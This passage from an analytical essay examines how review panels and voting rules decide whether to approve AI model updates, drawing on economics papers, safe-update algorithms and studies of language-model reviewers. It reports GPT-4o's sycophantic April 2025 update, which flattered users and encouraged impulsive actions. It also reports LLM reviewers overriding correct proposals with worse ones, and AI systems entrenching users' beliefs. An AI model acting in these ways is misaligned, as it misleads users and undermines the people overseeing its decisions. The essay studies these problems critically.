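The result about quality is stronger. If private gains are too small to make experts approve updates they think are bad, the update that wins in any such equilibrium has at least half the honest support of the best-supported update. An update's honest support is the total weight of the experts who are sure enough that it is good, so the guarantee is only as reliable as their judgement. In a repeated version, where each expert's weight depends on their record of correct predictions, honest voting is still an approximate equilibrium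 if the experts care little about payments far in the future.

The approval rule picks an update even if hardly anybody approves of it, so the incumbent, q, has no protection. In the main example, if the parties had equal weights and each approved whatever it preferred to q, x would win with three approvals and O could not stop it. A developer could add q to the ballot, but the payments depend on how the winning option turns out. An expert who helped q defeat a good update would face no penalty, because the update would never run and nobody would find out how good it was.

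## Reviewers who misjudge an update

In the earlier sections, parties blocked updates mostly because they wanted different things. Reviewers who want the same thing can also block an improvement if they misjudge what it does. To isolate this cause, suppose all the parties share one standard, by which every candidate is either better than the incumbent (a good update) or worse (a bad one), and differ only in the evidence they have seen.

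*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses organisations whose members have the same values but differ in judgement. Each member can reject a good project or approve a bad one. The organisation can make the same two errors, and how often it makes them depends on how it combines its members' verdicts.

If n reviewers judge independently, each approves an update with probability p, and the rule requires k approvals, then:

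*chance that the update passes = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)*

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Suppose five reviewers each approve a good update with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2.

| Approvals needed | Good updates that pass | Bad updates that pass | Best rule when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 67% | below 0.001 |
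| 2 | 99.95% | 26% | 0.001 to 0.04 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 0.04 to 1.4 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% | 1.4 to 51 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 51 to 1,845 |

Requiring unanimous approval blocks 41% of good updates, although each reviewer would reject only 10% of them. Requiring only three approvals lets nearly all good updates through, but also lets through about one bad update in seventeen.

The last column shows which rule does best. β is the total harm the bad updates would do if all of them passed, divided by the total benefit of the good ones. If half of all updates are good, and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, β is 1 and three approvals are best. Unanimity becomes best only when β is above 51. If β is above 1,845, the developer should reject every update without review.

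### More reviewers

With more reviewers, a unanimity rule rejects even more good updates. Ten reviewers of the same quality would all approve a good update only 35% of the time, and twenty would do so 12% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the panel, but by less than the number of reviewers added.

A large panel can do very well under a less demanding rule, such as majority vote. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the chance approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the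 majority less likely to be right, and the majority of a large panel is almost certainly wrong.

By the same law of large numbers, a large panel will almost never err if the required share of approvals lies between a reviewer's chance of approving a bad update and the chance of approving a good one. For the reviewers in the example, any fixed share between 20% and 90% works. Unanimity requires 100%, so a large panel that needs it will reject nearly every update.

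These results depend heavily on the reviewers making their errors independently. Suppose all five rely on one benchmark, which wrongly fails 10% of good updates and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. They then all vote the same way, so it doesn't matter how many approvals the rule requires. Unanimity now passes 90% of good updates instead of 59%, but it also passes 20% of bad ones instead of 0.03%.

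Reviewers also cost money. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, in which everybody evaluates every project, with a hierarchy, in which each member sees only the projects that the previous member approved. A hierarchy of five accepts the same updates as a unanimous committee of five. In the example, the hierarchy needs on average about 4.1 evaluations for a good update and 1.2 for a bad one, while the committee always needs five. But in the hierarchy a good update has to wait for five reviews in a row.

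### Second chances

A developer can resubmit a rejected update. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, study second chances by comparing a hierarchy of two with what they call a polyarchy, in which two firms decide separately and either may take up a project the other has turned down. With the probabilities above, the polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and 36% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 81% and 4%. The two systems reach different outcomes only when the evaluators disagree, which happens with 18% of good projects and 32% of bad ones. If β is 1, a split verdict should therefore count as a rejection.

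Allowing resubmission helps much more when the approval rule is strict. Suppose five reviewers must approve an update unanimously, and the developer can resubmit it unchanged. If the reviewers make fresh, independent errors each time, 93% of good updates and only 0.1% of bad ones pass within three attempts. Both rates are better than those from a single review requiring four approvals out of five, though resubmission takes up to three times as many evaluations. Such a panel delays good updates but doesn't lock in the incumbent.

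The result changes if reviewers repeat their mistakes. A security team that misunderstood an update will probably misunderstand it again next month, and a language model that reviews the same text with the same settings will tend to give the same verdict. The table shows how many good updates pass when approval must be unanimous and each reviewer still rejects 10% of them at the first attempt.

| Errors of judgement | One attempt | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
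|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh each time | 59% | 93% | 100% |
| Half of them permanent | 59% | 76% | 77% |
| All permanent | 59% | 59% | 59% |

In the middle row, each reviewer has a 5% chance of permanently objecting to a given good update, and there is only a 77% chance that none of the five does. When the errors come from one faulty benchmark, resubmitting the update achieves nothing until somebody repairs the benchmark. Errors of judgement therefore lock in an incumbent to the extent that they persist. When they do persist, a new test or a new reviewer may help more than another resubmission.

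Unlimited attempts also let every bad update pass eventually, if reviewers' errors on each attempt are independent of their earlier ones. This takes 3,125 attempts on average if approval must be unanimous, but about 17 if three approvals are enough, which a determined developer could manage.

Reviewers may respond by becoming stricter. When Sah and Stiglitz let evaluators choose how promising a project must look, the firms in a polyarchy set a higher bar than the bureaus in a hierarchy, because they know that other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see. This can reverse how the quality of the projects affects the comparison. With fixed error rates, a polyarchy does relatively better when more of the projects are good, but in their worked example with adjustable bars, it does better than a hierarchy when fewer than half are good.

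### Voting as if everyone else had approved

The figures so far assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that when a verdict must be unanimous, jurors who only want the right verdict have a reason to vote against their own evidence.

Suppose one of the five reviewers gets an unfavourable result when testing an update. Under unanimity, this reviewer's vote matters only if the other four approve, since otherwise the update is rejected anyway. If those four voted according to their own tests, the update is probably good, because four favourable results and one unfavourable one are 51 times as likely for a good update as for a bad one. Unless β is above 51, the reviewer should therefore approve the update despite the unfavourable result.

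If every reviewer reasons like this, an approval is little evidence that the update is good, and a reviewer with an unfavourable result again has reason to reject. In equilibrium, such reviewers approve only some of the time, about 45% when β is 1. The five reviewers then reject a quarter of good updates and pass 5.6% of bad ones. Bad updates pass about as often as they would under a rule of three approvals, so requiring unanimity has lost nearly all its protection against them.

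Unanimity compares less favourably when the panel is larger. With eleven reviewers and β still at 1, honest voting is an equilibrium if an update needs seven approvals, meaning no reviewer can do better by voting differently while the others vote honestly. The panel then rejects 0.3% of good updates and approves 0.2% of bad ones. Under unanimity, with reviewers voting strategically, it rejects 25% of good updates and approves 7.6% of bad ones.

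Sah and Stiglitz had also considered strategic members, and concluded that each should vote with their own evidence. But they compared this only with voting against the evidence. They left out the option of approving whatever the evidence shows, which jurors are tempted to do in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries have two features missing from that model. Jurors talk before they vote, and if they cannot agree, the result is a mistrial rather than an acquittal. He showed that with either feature added, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then minimises the chance of a wrong verdict.

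Suppose the five reviewers all report their test results before voting, and β is 1. Everybody can then see whether at least three results were favourable, and everybody wants to approve if they were. The vote will be unanimous either way, so requiring unanimity passes 99.1% of good updates and 5.8% of bad ones, the same as requiring three approvals. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members can pass on only a yes or a no, which is enough for this discussion as long as the reports come before the binding vote.

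An AI developer could also treat a split panel like a mistrial and run more tests. The current version would stay in use during the tests, so the process would still favour it, but one reviewer's refusal would no longer be enough to reject the update.

Reviewers must also be honest with each other. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) finds that a unanimity rule can support full sharing of evidence essentially only when everyone knows that they all have the same preferences. A panel that includes a security team and a large customer would find this condition hard to meet. If the security team suspects that the customer cares too little about safety, it may withhold a favourable test result, because under unanimity its refusal is enough to keep the incumbent.

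### Tests that favour the incumbent

Some learning methods build a reviewer into the training process. It keeps the old policy, meaning the system's rule for choosing actions, unless the data show with high confidence that the new one is acceptable. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g, which is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated chance of error δ. The algorithm must then satisfy:

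*the probability that it returns a solution with g above zero is at most δ.*

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses part of its data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the test cannot rule out unacceptable behaviour with the required confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and whatever was in use before can stay. In one demonstration on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted how insulin doses were calculated while guarding against more frequent low blood sugar.

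Such a test fixes the chance of approving a bad update, but the chance of rejecting a good one depends on the amount of data. Suppose an assistant is known to complete 80% of its tasks, and a new version would complete 82%. The developer adopts the new version only if a test shows with 95% confidence that it beats 80%. With 500 test tasks, the new version passes only about 3 times in 10. With 2,500 tasks, it passes about 8 times in 10. Small improvements are therefore the most likely to fail, and a developer with little data could reject a long series of them.

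A new version is easier to approve if it only has to be not much worse than the old one. If it has to be shown to complete more than 78% of tasks, the same version passes about 7 times in 10 with 500 test tasks. But a version that completes only 79% also passes about 1 time in 8, and repeated small losses can add up unless the developer keeps comparing new versions with a fixed old one. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that a bad one will be approved. If a test passes 5% of bad versions, a developer who tries twenty of them will get one through on average.

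Safe policy improvement looks for a new policy that is very unlikely to do worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a way to keep only part of the old policy. The new policy departs from the old one only where the data contain enough examples of an action in a situation, and copies it elsewhere. This avoids rejecting a whole update because of a few uncertain cases. However, the data come from the old policy, so an action that it never tries will never have enough examples. The old behaviour therefore persists in those situations unless somebody collects data in another way.

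The guarantees have needed a lot of data. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derived tighter bounds and showed on standard benchmarks that the baseline method can give its guarantee with considerably fewer samples. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian approach to three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method trains a model to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic safety limit, then tests it on separate data before accepting it. It returned safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. However, a second learned model scores the harm, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those scores are.

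### A reviewer that must prove its case

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured both errors using language models as reviewers. One model proposes a decision and another reviews it. Under what Ali calls broad override, the reviewer's recommendation takes effect whenever a program can read it. Under the evidence gate, it takes effect only if the reviewer correctly documents that the proposal breaks a binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks this record against the data. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome comes from the reviewer's authority, not its judgement.

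The experiment used two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and two sets of 96 tasks. In the first set, the models choose one of seven policies for seven people with different ideal points. A policy qualifies if it is close enough to one protected person's ideal point, and the best qualifying policy has the smallest total weighted distance from everyone's ideal points. In the second set, the models choose one of seven portfolios of public projects. A portfolio qualifies if it stays within a budget and reaches enough people in a protected group, and the best qualifying portfolio has the largest public benefit.

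Ali tested every task with three kinds of proposal: one that was already correct, one that broke the binding rule, and one that obeyed it but was not the best option. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the gate led to the best option than broad override did.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposal | Rule-breaking proposal | Permitted but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
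| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

With broad authority, each reviewer replaced 85 of the 96 correct policies with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these replacements, but it also prevented every improvement to a permitted proposal. Losing those improvements made little difference on the policy tasks, where the reviewers rarely found the best option anyway, but it mattered much more on the portfolio tasks, where Qwen would have found the best portfolio in 49 of 96 cases with broad authority and Mistral in 84.

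As Ali points out, the directions of these effects follow mostly from the rules, since a gate that forbids changes to permitted proposals can't spoil or improve them. The finding is how large the effects are, which implies that whether the gate is better depends on how often the original proposals are right. Among permitted portfolios, the gate gives more correct results with Qwen as reviewer if over 46% of the proposals are already correct, and with Mistral if over 68% are. The case for the gate is stronger if breaking the rule matters more than missing the best option, since the gate raised compliance by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral, averaged over the three kinds of portfolio proposal.

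The original form always asked for a recommendation, which might have pushed the reviewers to make changes. Ali therefore ran another test on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the reviewer could keep the proposal, replace it or refer it upwards. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals and all 48 that were permitted but could have been improved. It also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule, and made 27 of the other 29 comply. Mistral changed nearly every proposal. It replaced all 48 correct ones with worse ones. Of the 48 that were permitted but could have been improved, it found the best option for 30 and made 5 break the rule. Neither reviewer referred any case upwards.

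Ali also let the models write their own proposals for the 96 policy tasks. Only 8 of Qwen's proposals and 4 of Mistral's were correct, and most proposals were permitted but not the best. Compared with no review, Qwen with broad authority corrected 2 proposals and spoiled 7, while under the gate it corrected 1 and spoiled none. Mistral with broad authority corrected 6 and spoiled 4, while under the gate it changed no results. Ali acknowledges that a model reviewing proposals from its own family may share the proposer's blind spots.

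The experiment tests single decisions, not updates to a model, and a program could compute the right answer to every task. The closest parallel to reviewing updates is to treat the original proposal as the incumbent. The evidence gate then locks in every incumbent that obeys the binding rule, no matter how much better an alternative is. A developer that allowed updates only to repair documented safety violations would likewise lock in a safe but mediocre assistant.

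### An update approved despite doubts

OpenAI made the opposite error in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI chose the positive measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

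The favourable evidence was less independent than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to please them. The testers' impressions were a different kind of evidence, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of favourable and unfavourable results would give them.

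OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems based on qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. This gives the testers something closer to a veto. This policy would have stopped the April update, but we cannot infer from one bad release how many good updates the same doubts would stop, and OpenAI's account does not mention any earlier doubts that proved unfounded.

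The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, started to withdraw it on 28 April, and took about a day to restore the previous version. Going back quickly limits the harm a bad update can do, which lowers β and the number of approvals an update should need. The benefit is greatest for faults users notice within days, as they did here. If a fault takes a year to show, harm builds up for a year before anybody thinks of going back.

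## How earlier and later updates change the reviewers' votes

Reviewers have a reason to refuse to try an update if withdrawing it would take another vote that they expect to lose. Without that second vote, an update should be easy to try when the developer can withdraw it quickly. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o.

### Not knowing who will gain

Suppose any two of the three reviewers can approve an update and O has no vote. A candidate update gives the security team, A, better records of attacks, which the team values at 3. Retraining will also disturb the rest of the assistant's behaviour. Either the evaluator, B, or the customer, C, will gain 1 from this, and the other will lose 3. The two outcomes are equally likely.

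| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If B turns out to gain | +3 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| If C turns out to gain | +3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Expected beforehand | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

B and C each expect to lose 1, so they reject the update. If the update were already running, A and whichever of B and C had gained would vote to keep it. The outcome of the vote changes even though B and C have the probabilities right.

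Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) uses this mechanism to explain why governments reject trade reforms that most people would later support. In its first example, 60% of the population work in a sector that the reform would hurt. A third of them would move to the favoured sector. They and everyone already there would gain 0.2 each, and the rest would lose 0.2 each, so the reform would benefit 60% of the population. But nobody in the threatened sector knows who will manage to move, so each person there has an expected loss of 0.067, and this majority votes the reform down.

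The same uncertainty can lead voters to pass a bad reform. In their other illustration, 90% of people expect a small gain of 0.015, but after the reform 70% find that they have lost and can repeal it. But a rejected reform stays untested, so nobody learns that a majority would have liked it. Uncertainty about who gains therefore favours the status quo over time, even if it misleads voters equally often in both directions.

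As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, which then became the policy's strongest defender. These cases fit the theory, but they also fit an explanation given in a published comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004). It argues that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it rewards. Once they have moved, they may vote to keep a reform that they would have rejected even if they had known exactly how it would affect them. Likewise, a customer that has rebuilt its software around a new version of an assistant may oppose going back, although it never wanted the change.

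A test that showed in advance who would lose would get the update in the table approved. B and C would both vote against running the test, because each expects to lose 1 from the vote that would follow. Governments have few ways to test a trade reform in private, but an AI developer can often run a new version on stored cases without anybody's consent, and A has good reason to ask the developer to do so. B and C could still withhold their own cases.

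### Trials that end in a vote

Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, studies groups that can find out who gains from a reform only by trying it. A voter who turns out to lose from the reform may be outvoted by winners who want to keep it, which Strulovici calls the loser trap, and a voter who turns out to gain may see the others end it, which he calls winner frustration.

A small example shows how the approval rule affects these dangers. Suppose q is worth 10 to each of three reviewers. A new version will be worth 12 to each reviewer it suits and 0 to the others. It has a 70% chance of suiting each reviewer, independently of the others, and a free one-day trial would show each of them whether it does.

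A reviewer who could decide alone would always hold the trial, since it could go back to q if the new version proved unsuitable. But if any two reviewers can keep the new version, all three refuse the trial. Each has a 64% chance of gaining 2 and a 15% chance of losing 10 because the other two keep a version that is worthless to it.

| Value to a reviewer whom it suits | Approvals needed to keep it | Do they hold the trial? | Chance that they keep it | Expected value to each reviewer |
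|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | two of three | no | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | all three | yes | 34% | 10.7 |
| 20 | two of three | yes | 78% | 14.9 |
| 20 | all three | yes | 34% | 13.4 |

With the smaller gain, requiring unanimity makes the trial possible, because each reviewer knows it can block a version that doesn't suit it. With the larger gain, the reviewers would hold the trial under either rule, and requiring unanimity rejects too many versions that suit two of the three. Strulovici proves in general that no fixed number of approvals is best in all circumstances.

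In his main model, voters learn gradually whether the reform suits them. Those it suits receive a benefit at a random time, and those still waiting grow more pessimistic. Majority rule then ends trials too early to maximize total benefit. The voters still waiting value further learning less because they may not control later decisions, and they ignore the benefits that others already receive. In a very large group, they behave as if a trial could teach them nothing useful.

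News of a winner makes the remaining voters more willing to continue, as long as the winners are still a minority. Each new winner brings the loser trap closer, but a voter who hopes to become a winner also needs enough allies to keep the reform going.

Strulovici shows that raising the approval requirement on a fixed schedule can restore the highest total benefit to voters. A reform needs only a few known winners to continue at first, but it needs more later because a reform worth keeping should have produced more by then. A developer could copy this in a staged release by asking for evidence of benefit to more groups at each stage.

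However, the remedy depends on good news, and news about an AI update is often about faults. When voters learn mainly from bad experiences, majority rule can make a trial either too short or too long. Voters who have not yet encountered a fault may continue the trial at the expense of those who have.

All of these results are theorems about rational voters. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) tested a simpler version on people in a laboratory. In theory, the groups should have done best under a rule that allowed no votes in the middle of a trial, but they did better under simple majority, apparently because the extra votes let them correct mistakes.

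### When one update leads to another

Reviewers may also reject an update they like because it opens the way to one they don't. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) gives an example with three equal groups of voters. In the version here, one reviewer replaces each group, and any two can approve a change. A moderate update lets the assistant read a customer's files and suggest edits. A radical update would also let it make the edits unattended.

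| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate update | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Radical update | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The security team, A, can accept reading but not unattended editing. The customer, C, gains nothing from suggestions that its staff must check one by one, but would like an assistant that finishes the job. The evaluator, B, likes both updates.

The radical update can come only after the moderate one, and it becomes feasible with probability q. (In this example q stands for that probability and not for the incumbent.) If it does become feasible, B and C will vote for it. When the moderate update comes up for a vote, the reviewers therefore expect:

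*A: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q*

*C: (1 − q) × (−2) + q × 1 = 3q − 2*

A supports the moderate update only if q is below 1/3, and C only if q is above 2/3. B always supports it. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, A and C both reject it, A for fear that the radical update will follow and C for fear that it won't.

At q = 1/2, A and C each expect to lose 0.5 and B expects to gain 2.5, so the moderate update fails although the total expected gain is positive. The deadlock would disappear if the reviewers knew whether the radical update was feasible. B and C would approve the moderate update as a step towards the radical one if the radical one was feasible, and A and B would approve the moderate update for its own sake if it wasn't. A developer that wants the moderate update can therefore investigate the radical one first, without needing the reviewers' permission.

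### Why a promise to stop may not help

If the reviewers can make binding plans, A and B could agree to adopt the moderate update and never go further. This might solve the problem, since both prefer it to the incumbent, but C can also propose a plan. At q = 1/2, the plans are worth the following amounts.

| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the moderate update and stop | 1 | 2 | −2 |
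| Adopt it and continue if the radical update is feasible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

C can offer B the plan to continue, which both prefer to stopping. A can then point out to C that they would both do better with the incumbent. But A and B again prefer adopting the moderate update and stopping to keeping the incumbent. Each plan loses to another, so allowing promises replaces the deadlock with a cycle.

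Roessler and colleagues prove that this happens under a condition they call power consistency. The condition is that if two plans differ in only one later decision, any coalition able to settle that decision when it arises can also choose between the plans today. In the example, B and C could adopt the radical update later, so today they can also vote down a promise to stop.

Their theorem covers any finite series of yes-or-no decisions, under any approval rules, provided that no party is indifferent when it votes. If power consistency holds, then either no plan beats what the parties would do without promises, or the plans form a cycle that includes that outcome. The proof starts with a plan that beats the outcome without promises. Working backwards from the plan's last decision, we replace each choice with the one the parties would make if they reached that decision. Each replacement wins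 a vote, because the coalition that would make the choice later can also impose it now. The last replacement produces the outcome without promises, which completes the cycle.

A promise can help when the condition fails, for instance if this year's reviewers can bind next year's without their consent. But the people who later hold the votes will then have a reason to break it. Making the radical update harder to build lowers q. If q falls below 1/3, A will approve the moderate update without any promise.

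Reviewers can even block something that would benefit them all because they fear a later vote. Roessler and colleagues describe an economics department with three equal groups, deciding whether to invite a job candidate. The visit is worth 1 to every member if they then hire somebody else. It will also reveal whether the candidate works on macroeconomics or labour economics. In either case a majority will want to hire her, and one group will end up with −3 instead of 1. Which group loses depends on her field, and the two groups at risk each gain 2 if her field suits them. If both fields are equally likely, each of these groups expects to lose 0.5, so together they vote against the visit. Everybody would rather invite her and then hire somebody else than not invite her, but nobody believes that the department would do so. The earlier argument that honest, well-informed reviewers never block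 an update they all prefer therefore applies only if adopting it doesn't lead to further votes.

The parties can sometimes escape the cycle by ruling out plans that treat similar parties differently. Suppose three similar customers must each pay 2 to install an update that could run for two years. One of them, chosen at random, will gain 5.5 a year, and the other two will each lose 1 a year. The two losers will end the update after the first year. Including the installation cost, each customer loses 0.83 on average if the update runs for one year and gains 0.33 if it runs for two, so all three would like to commit to the full two years.

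But two of the customers would do better with a plan that stops early if the third turns out to be the winner, and other plans beat that one in turn. If the customers consider only plans that treat all of them alike, the two-year plan beats the rest. This restriction is less useful for a security team, an evaluator and a customer, because their situations differ from the start.

### When today's update becomes tomorrow's default

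In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study parties whose preferences change over time and whose latest decision stays in force as the default until they agree on another. Dziuda and Loeper find that the parties disagree more often than they would if today's decision had no effect on the next default, so a policy can stay in force after conditions have changed.

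Suppose A and C must both consent to any change, and the assistant currently has strict limits on what it may open. There are no attacks this month, so looser limits would be worth 1 more than strict ones to both A and C. Attacks have a 50% chance of beginning next month. If they do, looser limits would be worth 4 less than strict ones to A and 4 more to C. If they don't, both will still prefer looser limits.

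If A and C loosen the limits now and attacks follow, C will refuse to tighten them again. A would gain 1 this month but expects to lose 2 next month, so A refuses to loosen them. A would agree if the strict limits came back automatically at the end of the month. Both parties want looser limits today, but the strict limits stay because the two might disagree next month.

In Dziuda and Loeper's model, this effect can stop agreement altogether. This can happen however slightly the parties' preferences differ, provided they care enough about the future. The result is a theorem about a bargaining model, so it doesn't show how often reviewers of AI systems think this way. It does suggest that frequent refusals are poor evidence of deep disagreement about the updates themselves.

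### Reasons to hold back a veto

Parties who care about the future may also become more willing to let an update pass. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models groups in which each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. A proposal passes if nobody vetoes it, so standing aside has the effect of consent, unlike in the main example.

A member who would gain from a veto now may still stand aside, because the veto would harm later cooperation. The condition is:

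*0 < G ≤ βL*

G is the immediate gain from vetoing instead of standing aside, and L is the resulting loss of later benefits. β is the chance that the parties will deal with each other again, multiplied by the weight that the member gives to the next round. Suppose the evaluator would gain 2 now by vetoing and lose 5 later. If there is an 80% chance of another round and the evaluator gives it a weight of 0.9, β is 0.72. The expected loss, βL, is 3.6, which is more than the gain of 2, so the evaluator stands aside. If the chance falls to 40%, the expected loss is only 1.8, so the evaluator vetoes.

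The proposal passes only if every member meets the condition or has no wish to veto. The least willing member therefore limits what the group can adopt, no matter how many others object mildly.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina let two members take turns proposing to find out how much restraint the prospect of future rounds can support. A proposal of size x gives the proposer x and takes x from the other member, who loses c instead by vetoing it. If anybody vetoes or departs from the agreed size, the two pass only empty proposals from then on. A member who never vetoes loses x now, gains x in the next round, and continues to alternate. If another round is always certain and each round has δ times the weight of the one before, these losses and gains add up to −x/(1 + δ), compared with −c for a veto. The member will therefore tolerate proposals as large as c(1 + δ). If c is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the limit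 is 0.9, whereas a member who ignored the future would tolerate at most 0.5.

The higher limit depends on a believable threat to punish a veto by making empty proposals. After a veto, however, a proposer would do better to offer something small that the other member will accept. If proposers are free to do so, the threat is not believable and the limit falls back to c. Restricting what members may propose can preserve the higher limit.

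Most reviewers of AI models never get a turn to propose an update, so this reason for restraint does not apply to them. They may have other reasons, such as keeping their access to the developer's systems or getting more paid work. These can also persuade them not to veto a bad update, so fewer vetoes don't always mean better decisions.

van Elteren and Kleshnina also examined the records of the Antarctic Treaty, under which each member government present can block a decision. They compared 366 proposals made since 1991. The governments adopted 80% of proposals to revise an existing arrangement at the meeting where these were first submitted, but only 38% of proposals for something new. In 2025, for example, they approved a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species.

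The figures show that a body in which everyone has a veto can keep making decisions. They don't show how often members held back a veto to preserve future cooperation, because the records seldom include members' reasons for standing aside. New proposals may also have been more controversial. In simulations, pairs of learning programs often agreed even when one could have gained by breaking its own rule, so a long record of agreement is weak evidence that the agreement would survive a dispute.

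### Systems that influence their reviewers

So far each reviewer has formed its own view of an update. But the people who judge an assistant may also use it, and its answers may change what they think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models and their users can lead each other into a shared false belief. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief has become dominant and very hard to change, whether or not anybody votes on it.

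In their model, N − 1 users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps receiving new measurements with random errors. The system combines the users' beliefs and reports the result. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs. The system makes the same mistake with the users, so both count old evidence again in every round.

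How much this matters depends on trust. λ1 is the weight that the system gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ2 is the weight that each user gives to the system's. When confidence travels from the users to the system and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The threshold is therefore:

*(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1*

At or below the threshold, new measurements eventually correct the errors, and the group reaches the truth with probability 1. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements dominate because they have been recycled most often, and the group reaches the truth with probability 0.

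With 100 users, the product passes the threshold if both weights are above 0.1. With three reviewers, both would have to be above about 0.58. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give less weight to a report that combines many voices, so a large number of users does not guarantee a false belief. Fact-checking and knowledge the system gets elsewhere also make a false belief less likely.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, as the users and another copy as a trusted authority that summarised their opinions. On four controversial topics from an internet forum, the users' opinions converged towards one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies told to trust the authority. The simulation is weaker evidence about people, especially since the copies received no new facts during the discussion.

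Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a year's record of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, covering about 838,000 conversations and 167,000 people. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one.

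When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not. They call the evidence early-stage, since something else may have changed on those dates. A loss of variety also doesn't show that users have become fixed in a false belief.

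Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a slower effect, in which a personal assistant learns its user's values and then reinforces them. The user's values also move towards whatever suits current conditions. Suppose those conditions change at a steady speed v. Leaving out random changes and differences between neighbours, their equations imply that the user lags behind by:

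*(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)*

Here w is the rate at which users learn from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the user. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the lag is three times as long as it would be without the assistant. Under steady change the lag stays constant, so users keep adapting, but later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an influence of fixed strength can hold people to outdated values, and they suggest that the strength should adapt. The results come from equations and simulations, not observations of users.

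Either process could affect the review of updates. A customer who has worked with an assistant for years may judge answers by standards learned from it, so a better candidate may look worse than the incumbent. None of these studies measured votes on updates, so this is a conjecture. One could test it by asking reviewers who have never used the incumbent to judge the same candidates.

### What survives repeated selection

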